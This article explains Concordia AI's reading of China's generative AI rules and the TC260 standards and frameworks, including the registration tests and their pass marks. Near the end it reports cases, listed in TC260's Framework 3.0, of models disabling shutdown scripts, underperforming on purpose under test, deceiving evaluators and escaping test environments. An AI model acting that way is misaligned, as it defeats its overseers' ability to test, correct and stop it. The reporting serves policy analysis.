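# Concordia AI's analysis of China's TC260 standards and generative AI rules

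## Who is Concordia AI, and which Chinese rules does it analyse?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Since 2023 it has published reports and a newsletter in English on how China governs AI and how Chinese scientists and companies address its risks. Much of that writing covers rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The CAC is China's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. In July 2023, the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures, the binding rules on public generative AI services. TC260 works closely with the CAC and drafts many of the technical requirements that companies follow to comply.

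Officials wrote most of these rules to control content and protect data. Concordia AI examines whether the rules also address severe risks from the most capable AI systems, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and if not, whether regulators could later use them for that purpose. The answer depends largely on what counts as an AI safety rule, which differs between Chinese and English.

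### The organisation

In 2023 the organisation used two names. Its newsletter was already called Concordia AI, but its first large report was on a website under the name Concordia Consulting. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, describe it as a certified social enterprise (a business that sells services to pursue a social aim) and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. They wrote the report for Concordia AI, so this is a self-description. The organisation has taken consulting fees from companies in the region and reports no government funding. It has an office in Singapore, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*.

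Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and runs it. He worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a Singapore government page. Kwan Yee Ng, who studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University, was its senior programme manager in 2024 and now oversees its international work. Jason Zhou is the first-named author of the 2024 report. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the recent newsletters.

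Concordia AI advises on Chinese AI safety and governance, works to build a technical safety field in China, and promotes international cooperation. It serves as deputy chief expert of a safety committee in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that four central government departments oversee. For researchers, it ran what it calls China's first fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment. It also co-hosted a full-day forum in Beijing in June 2023, where staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spoke alongside Chinese academics. As part of its international work, a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief staff on China's approach, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted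 to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

So Concordia AI takes part in the system it describes. That gives it access and also gives it something to lose.

### The reports

Ng explained the purpose of the reports in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). After ChatGPT launched, some influential people argued that China did not care about the risks of advanced AI and was unlikely to act on them. Few people outside China could read the documents needed to check whether this was true.

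Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* dates the first report to 23 October 2023. Tse shared it with other participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park soon afterwards. The report was about 160 pages long and covered China's domestic AI governance, its position in international governance, technical safety research, expert views, AI laboratories' practices, and public opinion.

The second, dated 14 May 2024, updated its coverage of those six subjects. Domestic governance takes up 19 of its 107 slides, counting the dividers. The registration regime for generative AI and TC260's main document on the subject get roughly one slide each. That leaves very little room for detailed legal analysis, so the newsletter is often a better source for Concordia AI's reading of a particular rule.

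Concordia AI released the third report at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It covers May 2024 to June 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the conference. The report also covers how the authorities enforce domestic rules. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, cites it on enforcement by the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology. A fourth edition followed on 14 July 2026, this time with an interactive website.

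Concordia AI publishes the newsletter between reports. In *AI Safety in China #1*, it promised an edition about every two weeks and a focus on "extreme risks from frontier AI models". The newsletter's archive shows number 31 on 29 October 2026, so numbered issues have averaged less than one a month, with special editions in between. Concordia AI also keeps a public database of Chinese AI governance documents.

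### The layers of Chinese AI policy

China governs AI through many documents that vary widely in how binding they are, rather than through a single statute like the European Union's AI Act. Treating these documents as one thing causes much confusion in English-language discussion. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), which reviews 2024, sorts them into five layers: guidance from the national leadership, regulations and other policies of the central government, ethics rules for science and technology, standards that companies adopt voluntarily, and measures by local governments. The table splits the standards layer further because TC260 publishes several kinds of document.

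| Layer | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National guidance | Communist Party leadership, State Council | Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | Sets priorities for ministries |
| Regulation | CAC, sometimes with other ministries | Interim Measures, July 2023 | Binds providers |
| Science and technology ethics | Ministry of Science and Technology and others | Ethics review rules, 2023 | Requires reviews of certain research and development |
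| National standard | TC260 drafts it, under the national standards administration | Basic Requirements, April 2025 version | Voluntary, with more authority than a technical document |
| Technical document | TC260 | Basic Requirements, February 2024 version | Voluntary on paper; regulators rely on it |
| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | None of its own |
| Local policy | Provinces and major cities | AI policies of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong | Local; mostly promotes development |

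The top layer matters because ministries take their direction from it. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting that the party's Central Committee holds roughly every five years to set domestic objectives, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". This call set no rule for companies to follow, but Concordia AI expected that officials would certainly act on it, though the specific steps remained unclear.

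Binding duties start one layer down, with regulations on specific types of AI. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the second report, counts three: one for recommendation algorithms, one for "deep synthesis" (roughly, deepfakes) and one for generative AI services. The CAC led most of this work. Concordia AI describes the agency as responsible for content control, data security and privacy, among other things, which explains a lot about the resulting rules. The state planning agency and the Ministry of Science and Technology also signed the Interim Measures, though neither had signed the two earlier regulations. Concordia AI took their involvement as a sign of greater interest in developing the technology.

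A national AI law would rank above these regulations. The State Council announced plans for one in June 2023, and scholars soon published their own drafts, but the government has moved slowly. Its 2025 legislative plan included only a general commitment to advance legislative work for the "healthy development of AI", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) noted. In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. *AI Safety in China #23* covered the article, which creates no binding duties. In October 2026, the newsletter was still reporting on expert drafts of a national law.

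TC260 belongs to the standards layer. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call it China's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). It is a committee under the Standardization Administration of China and has no power to punish anyone, but its documents acquire force through the CAC's procedures. Before a company can offer a public chatbot, it must register the service, which requires completing a security assessment. According to Concordia AI, that assessment tests the model against a bank of questions on the risks listed in TC260's Basic Requirements. The CAC's provincial office and then its national office must approve. A provider therefore has to follow the Basic Requirements to be registered.

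Concordia AI has not always distinguished technical documents from national standards. In their slides, Zhou, Ng and Tse called the February 2024 version of the Basic Requirements China's "first national standard on generative AI security". Five months later Ng described the same text as a technical document that TC260 was still developing into a voluntary national standard, "one that is more authoritative". The later description is correct, since the text became a national standard only in April 2025. The error is small, but a reader who had only the slides would think that China had already settled its requirements when TC260 was still rewriting them.

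The AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, is even less binding. Concordia AI says it is "not a formal standard". TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The framework obliges nobody, and Concordia AI describes no step in the registration process that depends on it. Its influence will probably come through later standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft list of standards it might write, including some on loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

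China's central government often tries a measure in a few provinces before adopting it nationally, so local policy can come before national policy. By October 2024, Ng had identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These policies all aim mainly at growth, with some provisions on ethics and safety testing.

### What Concordia AI counts as safety

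Zhou, Ng and Tse confine their report to "frontier AI risks" and take their definition from the 2023 UK summit. They classify AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. The report covers highly capable general-purpose models, which they take to include GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced, but not the older GPT-3. It covers narrow systems only if they work in a dangerous domain such as bioengineering, so it excludes the game-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure model AlphaFold.

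Those examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now far behind the models of 2026, so which models count as "frontier" changes over time. The list of harms has changed less. Concordia AI now runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 developers, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* lists four domains that the platform tracks: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab in 2025 adds large-scale persuasion, strategic deception, self-replication and a few others. The four monitored domains are a serviceable test for judging a Chinese rule.

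Zhou, Ng and Tse focus on non-military risks, so they leave out lethal autonomous weapons and the report doesn't cover how the Chinese armed forces use AI. They also leave out most of AI "security", which they define as preventing AI systems from being attacked or compromised, such as through theft of a model's weights, leaks of its data or break-ins at the buildings that house it. They use "safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, including accidents and misuse. They include some topics that fit both definitions, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks and a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail.

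English distinguishes safety from security, but Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both. The phrase 人工智能安全 can therefore mean AI safety, AI security or both. Where the context does not show which is meant, Concordia AI writes "safety/security", which is clumsy but avoids guessing what the drafters meant.

Official translators also have to guess whether the Chinese term means "safety" or "security". They chose "safety" in the English version of the Third Plenum resolution, where translations of some earlier documents had "security", and Concordia AI noted the change. It may well reflect a shift in thinking. But the Chinese term had not changed, so someone who compared only the English texts could mistake what may be only a different translator's choice for a new policy.

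Two rules show how much the definition matters. The first, of a kind found in TC260's Basic Requirements, requires a chatbot provider to keep its output free of material that violates "core socialist values", the party's official list of social and political ideals. The second is hypothetical and would require the provider to test, before registration, whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ng suggests that regulators could plausibly add such a test to the existing self-assessments if they became concerned.

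Both are 安全 rules in Chinese, a word that covers safety and security. Neither is mainly about security as Concordia AI uses the English word, since neither protects the model from attack. The weapons rule is a safety rule, and the content rule might be one too, if one accepts the official view that forbidden text does broad harm to society. But the content rule doesn't count as a "frontier" safety rule, because a banned slogan is about as harmful from a weak model as from a strong one, whereas giving useful advice on pathogens takes a capable model. Concordia AI therefore classes the content rule as "content security" and looks for rules like the weapons rule.

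Some critics would not class the content rule as a safety rule at all. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On that view, censorship is one of the harms, and treating it as a separate category is too lenient. Concordia AI's scope does not require it to take a position on this.

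The scope affects how Concordia AI's findings should be read. In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that China had issued no new binding regulations relating to frontier AI in the previous six months. On the same slide, they counted at least 117 generative AI products registered since August 2023 under a regime whose central step is an 安全 assessment. Both statements are accurate, but a summary that left "frontier" out of the first would make China appear idle on AI safety when its regulators were vetting chatbots one by one.

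## What did Concordia AI conclude about the generative AI measures?

In its October 2023 report, Concordia AI concluded that China had built powerful tools for governing AI and was not using them against frontier AI risks, but could do so later. The main tools are the algorithm registry, in which providers file information about their algorithms, and the security assessment that accompanies a filing. The text of the Interim Measures supports much of this conclusion. The CAC can change what companies test without amending the regulation, but the regulation gives it no authority over models that a company does not release.

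### Whom the measures cover

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Selling access through a programming interface (API) counts as providing a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it.

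Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption applies however capable the model is, so a company could train the strongest model in China and use it internally without having to file with the CAC under these rules.

The April 2023 draft was less clear about whether the rules covered laboratories. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated its scope as covering the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public, which would include laboratories. But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products in order to serve the public, which would exclude pure research. The final text resolved the ambiguity by exempting pure research.

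Neither version mentions companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In 2025, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in the journal *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and so exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. Concordia AI highlighted that they also suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because open ones could be misused. The exemption matters a good deal because Chinese companies release the weights of some of their best models.

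### What a provider must do

Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the CAC already used in its rules for other internet services. Before launch, providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the registry. The registry came out of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which predate ChatGPT, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) says it later became a cornerstone of the regulatory system.

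The article refers to "relevant state provisions" instead of listing what the assessment must test. TC260's Basic Requirements now supply those details, including numerical pass marks. This drafting choice is the strongest support in the text for Concordia AI's argument, because it lets officials replace the tests without changing the regulation.

After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict their access or cut them off, and must keep records and report the activity. During an inspection, it must explain its training data and algorithms and give officials technical help. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order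 corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### What the CAC relaxed in 2023

The CAC rewrote much of the draft after public comment.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an assessment | Every generative AI service for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
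| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no retraining deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Registered users sign a service agreement |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

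The accuracy rule was the most serious obstacle for companies because chatbots regularly produce false statements. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the draft's requirement potentially insurmountable. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final text was more lenient toward immature services and put more weight on development.

A few changes went the other way. Only the final text requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. The draft had told providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, which was the closest either version came to naming a frontier risk. The final text replaced that list of examples with "illegal activities", which is broad enough to include malware but doesn't name it.

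In its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI read the relaxation as a signal that the government supports developing AI capabilities. That reading fits the text of the measures, but companies had a harder time in 2023 than the text suggests. In a July 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that companies held back models for three to six months while regulators finished the measures and worked through the first approvals. Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance registered models on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect.

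### The argument that China could redirect its tools

By May 2024, Concordia AI could show that the system was in regular use, with more than 900 registered deep synthesis algorithms in addition to the 117 or more generative AI products. China still had no new binding rules on frontier AI. Concordia AI also observed that the existing rules impose compliance costs that companies in most other countries don't face, and that they let regulators experiment with tools that could later be used to regulate frontier AI.

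Sheehan describes a similar burden. He said approvals were essentially licences in 2023 and have since become more like registration, but companies still spend many staff hours running tests and submitting results. Nearly all of that work concerns political and social content.

In October 2024, Kwan Yee Ng gave the example of a biological weapons test. Developers already complete a self-assessment when they register, so officials who became concerned would only have to add one to it. Ng also reported that a senior official of the national legislature had suggested a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and running local trials over immediately passing a national AI law. If that preference holds, officials are more likely to adapt existing tools than to turn to new legislation.

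Others outside Concordia AI have reached similar conclusions. An expert interviewed by Sixth Tone thought the registry could one day help regulate artificial general intelligence. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Chinese government already has the means to make companies adopt frontier safety policies. These are published commitments on how a company will test and control dangerous models, and no leading Chinese company had published one when the essay appeared.

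Concordia AI claimed only that officials "could" redirect the tool, so no event can show that it was wrong, even if they never do. Three years after the first report, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It is more useful to ask how much the CAC would have to change to redirect it.

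### What a regulator would have to change

Changing what companies test is the easy part legally, because the CAC would need new test requirements, not a new regulation. Sheehan said in July 2026 that the required tests did not include cyberattacks, and he expected the CAC to add them once Chinese models approached the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The CAC had already taken a step in that direction during a campaign against problems in AI applications, when the developer MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. That is the best evidence so far for Concordia AI's view, although it concerns one company and a filter on output, whereas Ng had described a test before registration.

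Tests of what a model is able to do would be harder to write than content tests. A content test can put questions to a model and count the forbidden answers. A model that refuses a question about pathogens passes such a test, but it may still provide the information to someone who words the request cleverly. Measuring a model's abilities takes specialists and much more time.

Companies test their own models first, then give the CAC accounts and API access. Historically they have not had to hand over the weights. Accounts are enough to check for banned content, but evaluators would usually need deeper access to see what a model can do with its safeguards removed. A lack of skilled staff also limits testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes institutions with authority over AI that lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, and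 finds versions of the problem in both China and the United States.

Another part of China's government has some of the expertise. In February 2026, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark now includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The CAC could adopt such tests or ask CAICT to run them, but it would have to share some of its role with another ministry's institute.

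The assessment comes just before public launch, which is early enough to stop a chatbot from helping a member of the public make a weapon, but too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory or a system escaping its developers' control during testing. China's science and technology ethics reviews apply during research and development, but only for certain uses of AI. In 2023, Concordia AI described that review system as still under construction, and by May 2024 it had found little new information on how companies carry out the reviews.

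Article 17 selects services by their influence on public opinion, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that designs proteins for a few laboratories could fall outside the article, even though Concordia AI's definition of frontier AI expressly includes dangerous narrow systems of that kind. Coverage of updates is also incomplete. According to Sheehan, companies do not run the full set of tests or register again for every release, and the registry lists far fewer models than DeepSeek or Alibaba have put online.

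Changing the stage or the range of models would take an amendment to the Interim Measures or a different law. The CAC could keep almost everything else: the filing route, the test access, the inspection power and the threat of suspension. It could also keep its informal contacts, which may matter more than the written rules. Sheehan said that, at least until a year or two earlier, the CAC called companies' policy staff to weekly meetings. He thought a company would be "very bold and self-destructive" to release a far more capable model without warning officials first, even if it had met every formal requirement. So in practice the CAC would probably hear about a dangerous model early, but that would not give it a test or a legal ground for stopping the model.

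### The expert drafts of an AI law

Chinese scholars have already described what a redirected registry might look like. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a "Model Law" in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI contributed to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of comments on the first version. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law led a separate draft in March 2024. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* presents that draft as suggestions from scholars.

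Concordia AI's 2023 report used the CASS draft as its main example. The draft builds on the algorithm registry and would require companies to get a licence in riskier cases, where they now need only to file. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the draft also proposes a dedicated AI regulator and separate duties for foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on. The licence would, in effect, give a firmer legal basis to the kind of control the CAC exercised for a few months in 2023.

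The drafts would close some of the gaps in the Interim Measures. Both contain special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, though Concordia AI noted that neither specifies the size. Size is a crude measure of capability, but a better one than influence on public opinion. A dedicated regulator might also gather the technical staff that the CAC lacks. The drafts are weaker on open models because both include exemptions for open-source AI. Depending on how legislators worded those exemptions, a company could face strict rules for a closed model and light ones for an equally capable model that anyone can download and modify.

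None of this is law. The State Council's 2024 plan listed an AI law as under preparation for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan was vaguer. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed an "AI Basic Law", which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as shorter and limited to principles. In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* reported that China intends to speed up AI legislation.

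### What has changed since 2025

The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. Because the article sits in a chapter on general support for cybersecurity, Concordia AI read it as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. The article also does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Concordia AI saw it as part of a broader habit of adding AI clauses to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the revision took effect on 1 January 2026 and thought it might lead to further rules. The two readings are compatible, because ministries can cite a general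 commitment to oversight when they draft duties later.

Regulators have since shown that they will write new binding rules when a harm worries them enough. In 2026 they issued rules on psychological harm to users of AI companions (chatbots that imitate a friend or partner), including a ban on virtual partners for minors. But the CAC has so far mainly issued warnings about frontier AI risks.

On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged two such risks, loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. Both are on Concordia AI's own list of frontier risks, and the second is close to the example Ng chose two years earlier. Ng's condition for redirecting the tools was that regulators become concerned, and the CAC has now partly met it.

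The political setting has also changed. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina cautioned that it was still unclear whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wanted to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. Chen's ministry is separate from the CAC, and a new system would not necessarily use the CAC's registry.

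## How did it read TC260's standards?

Concordia AI concluded that TC260's requirements for chatbots are about content security and contain no measures against frontier AI risks. It found that TC260's non-binding framework names those risks but proposes few measures against them. The texts support both conclusions. In 2025, TC260 turned the requirements into a national standard and cut their only sentence about frontier risks, which made the two documents differ even more.

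### The tests in the Basic Requirements

TC260 published its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024 to set out how companies should carry out the security assessment they need for registration. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the document into English. The organisations that drafted it include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, which also have to pass its tests.

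The tests depend on a list of 31 risks in an appendix. A piece of training data or a model's answer passes if it contains none of them. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism or spreading false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health. The remaining two, inaccurate content and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

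| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass | 160 |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% pass | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% pass | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
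| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 refused |

A company must manually check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. A sample of 4,000 can therefore contain up to 160 bad items. The company must also check each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category from China's rules on online content.

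To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and should update it every month. It then runs three checks, one by human reviewers, one by keyword matching and one by a trained classifier, each on at least 1,000 questions from the bank. The model has to reach 90% on each check.

TC260 tests both whether a model refuses bad questions and whether it answers acceptable ones. For the second test, a company needs a bank of questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses anything political would therefore fail.

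Companies have some flexibility in meeting these pass marks. A company may test itself or hire an outside assessor, and three senior people must sign an in-house report. If the company fails a requirement, it can explain how it achieved the same effect by other means or how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the service meets the requirements "partially", and regulators have to decide whether that is good enough.

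### Where the frontier risks were

In its Spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI described the document as focused on content security, with a brief mention of frontier risks and "no concrete measures" for them. The mention is one sentence in a chapter of general provisions. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

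The document's structure supports Concordia AI's reading more strongly than its slide suggests. The assessment covers chapters 5 to 8, but the sentence is in chapter 4, so a provider could ignore the sentence and still report that it fully met the requirements.

Some of the 31 risks could catch dangerous answers anyway. A question about making a nerve agent might come under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", for which the company should write at least 50 questions. If it wrote exactly 50, all about weapons, in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 could still pass, because the test allows 100 failures. The refusal test is only slightly tighter. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 were about weapons, a draw of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered all 12 could still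 pass, because it may answer 15 questions that it should have refused. A pass rate may be a sensible measure of how often a chatbot produces slurs or banned slogans, but it is a poor measure of help with weapons, because a single good answer could be all the help someone needs.

Concordia AI's summary of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains two minor errors, neither of which affects its conclusion. It lists "corpus watermarking" among the document's main concerns, where CSET's translation has "corpus annotation", meaning people labelling training data. It also calls the document a "national standard", which Concordia AI corrected in its year-end review for 2024. That mistake is easy to make, as CSET calls the text a "standard" in its introduction to the full translation but describes it on its web page as technical documentation meant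 to inform a future standard.

### What survived in the national standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the standard largely replicates the 2024 document and is still only a "recommended standard".

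The 31 risks and their five categories are unchanged. The pass marks are also the same, but most have moved to an appendix "for reference". The main text still requires 90% of model answers to pass and still sets the 5% limit on bad data sources. The appendix takes up more than half of the translation and lists which records assessors should read, what they should sample and whom they should interview.

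TC260 also dropped some requirements that had little to do with content. The 2024 document required providers to assess the supply chain for their chips and software, and to build only on foundation models that their developers had filed with the authorities. Neither requirement is in the 2025 standard. Its additions include regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. These additions are mostly security measures, as Concordia AI uses the term.

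The 2025 translation omits the passage on long-term risks and does not mention deception, self-replication, malware, or biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI had noticed the omission at the draft stage and recorded it in a footnote to its year-end review. When the final standards came out, it wrote in *AI Safety in China #21* that they continued the drafts' focus on current harms instead of emerging frontier risks.

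The footnote gives no reason for the removal. TC260 deleted the whole chapter, most of which explained how the document related to the Interim Measures and other laws, so it may have been tidying the text rather than taking a position on frontier risks. The deletion did not remove any duty that anyone had been checking. But in May 2024 Concordia AI had seen "growing interest in frontier capabilities and safety testing" in China's voluntary standards, and TC260 then removed the passage on frontier risks from the most important of those standards.

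### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 also addressed frontier risks in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 9 September 2024 during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI, which come from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems, and those that arise when people apply it, which may be online, physical, cognitive or ethical. It covers the risks that people could misuse AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that AI could become uncontrollable in the future.

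Issue 17 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" but found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". The framework offered more general measures, namely research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. These could help with frontier risks, but none specifies what a developer should do about a model that can assist with a pathogen.

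Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of version 1.0, classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Grading gives regulators a way to decide which systems to treat most strictly.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer analysed version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment a month later and found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0. Like Concordia AI, they stressed that the framework is not binding, but they put more weight on the idea that it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They also noted that the CAC guided the work and that TC260 released the framework with the national computer emergency response centre, which also helped to draft the Basic Requirements.

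Concordia AI had checked whether each frontier risk in version 1.0 came with a measure to address it. Sheehan and Singer were more interested in where Chinese policy was heading. The two approaches are compatible, and agreement between them is some evidence that their readings are right, because Carnegie is a separate organisation with its own China specialists. It is weaker evidence than it would be if the two organisations had no ties, since Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had contributed to another Carnegie paper on AI risks in 2024.

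Geopolitechs offered a different explanation for the yearly updates. It suggested that the framework let the CAC keep its influence without rushing to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules. If so, the framework may partly be a substitute for regulation, and a longer list of risks in each version does not necessarily bring a regulation any closer.

### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The main change since 2025 is the attention to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Concordia AI led its 23 September newsletter with the new version and linked it to the coming meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

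TC260's descriptions of frontier risks are now much more specific. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of the technology. The risk list includes models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, or hide what they can do. One box describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. Another section covers agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

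These are examples of loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four domains that Concordia AI monitors. They also matter for testing, because if a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, passing is weaker evidence that it is safe. TC260 notes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, but the Basic Requirements do not account for it.

Version 3.0 still lists frontier risks alongside many others, including biased training data, faulty synthetic data, robots that injure people, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. It is a broad statement of official concerns, so quoting only the passages on loss of control would misrepresent its balance.

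TC260's new version is also more practical, with a chapter of technical countermeasures, a section of guidance for developers, an appendix on grading risks and a separate risk management framework for agents. The agent framework runs to about nine pages in Chinese, compared with about six for the technical countermeasures to all risks combined. It partly answers Concordia AI's complaint about version 1.0, though its length doesn't show whether its measures would work. The grading principles also consider a system's level of intelligence, along with its use and scale. This comes closer to measuring how dangerous a model is than the Interim Measures' test of influence on public opinion.

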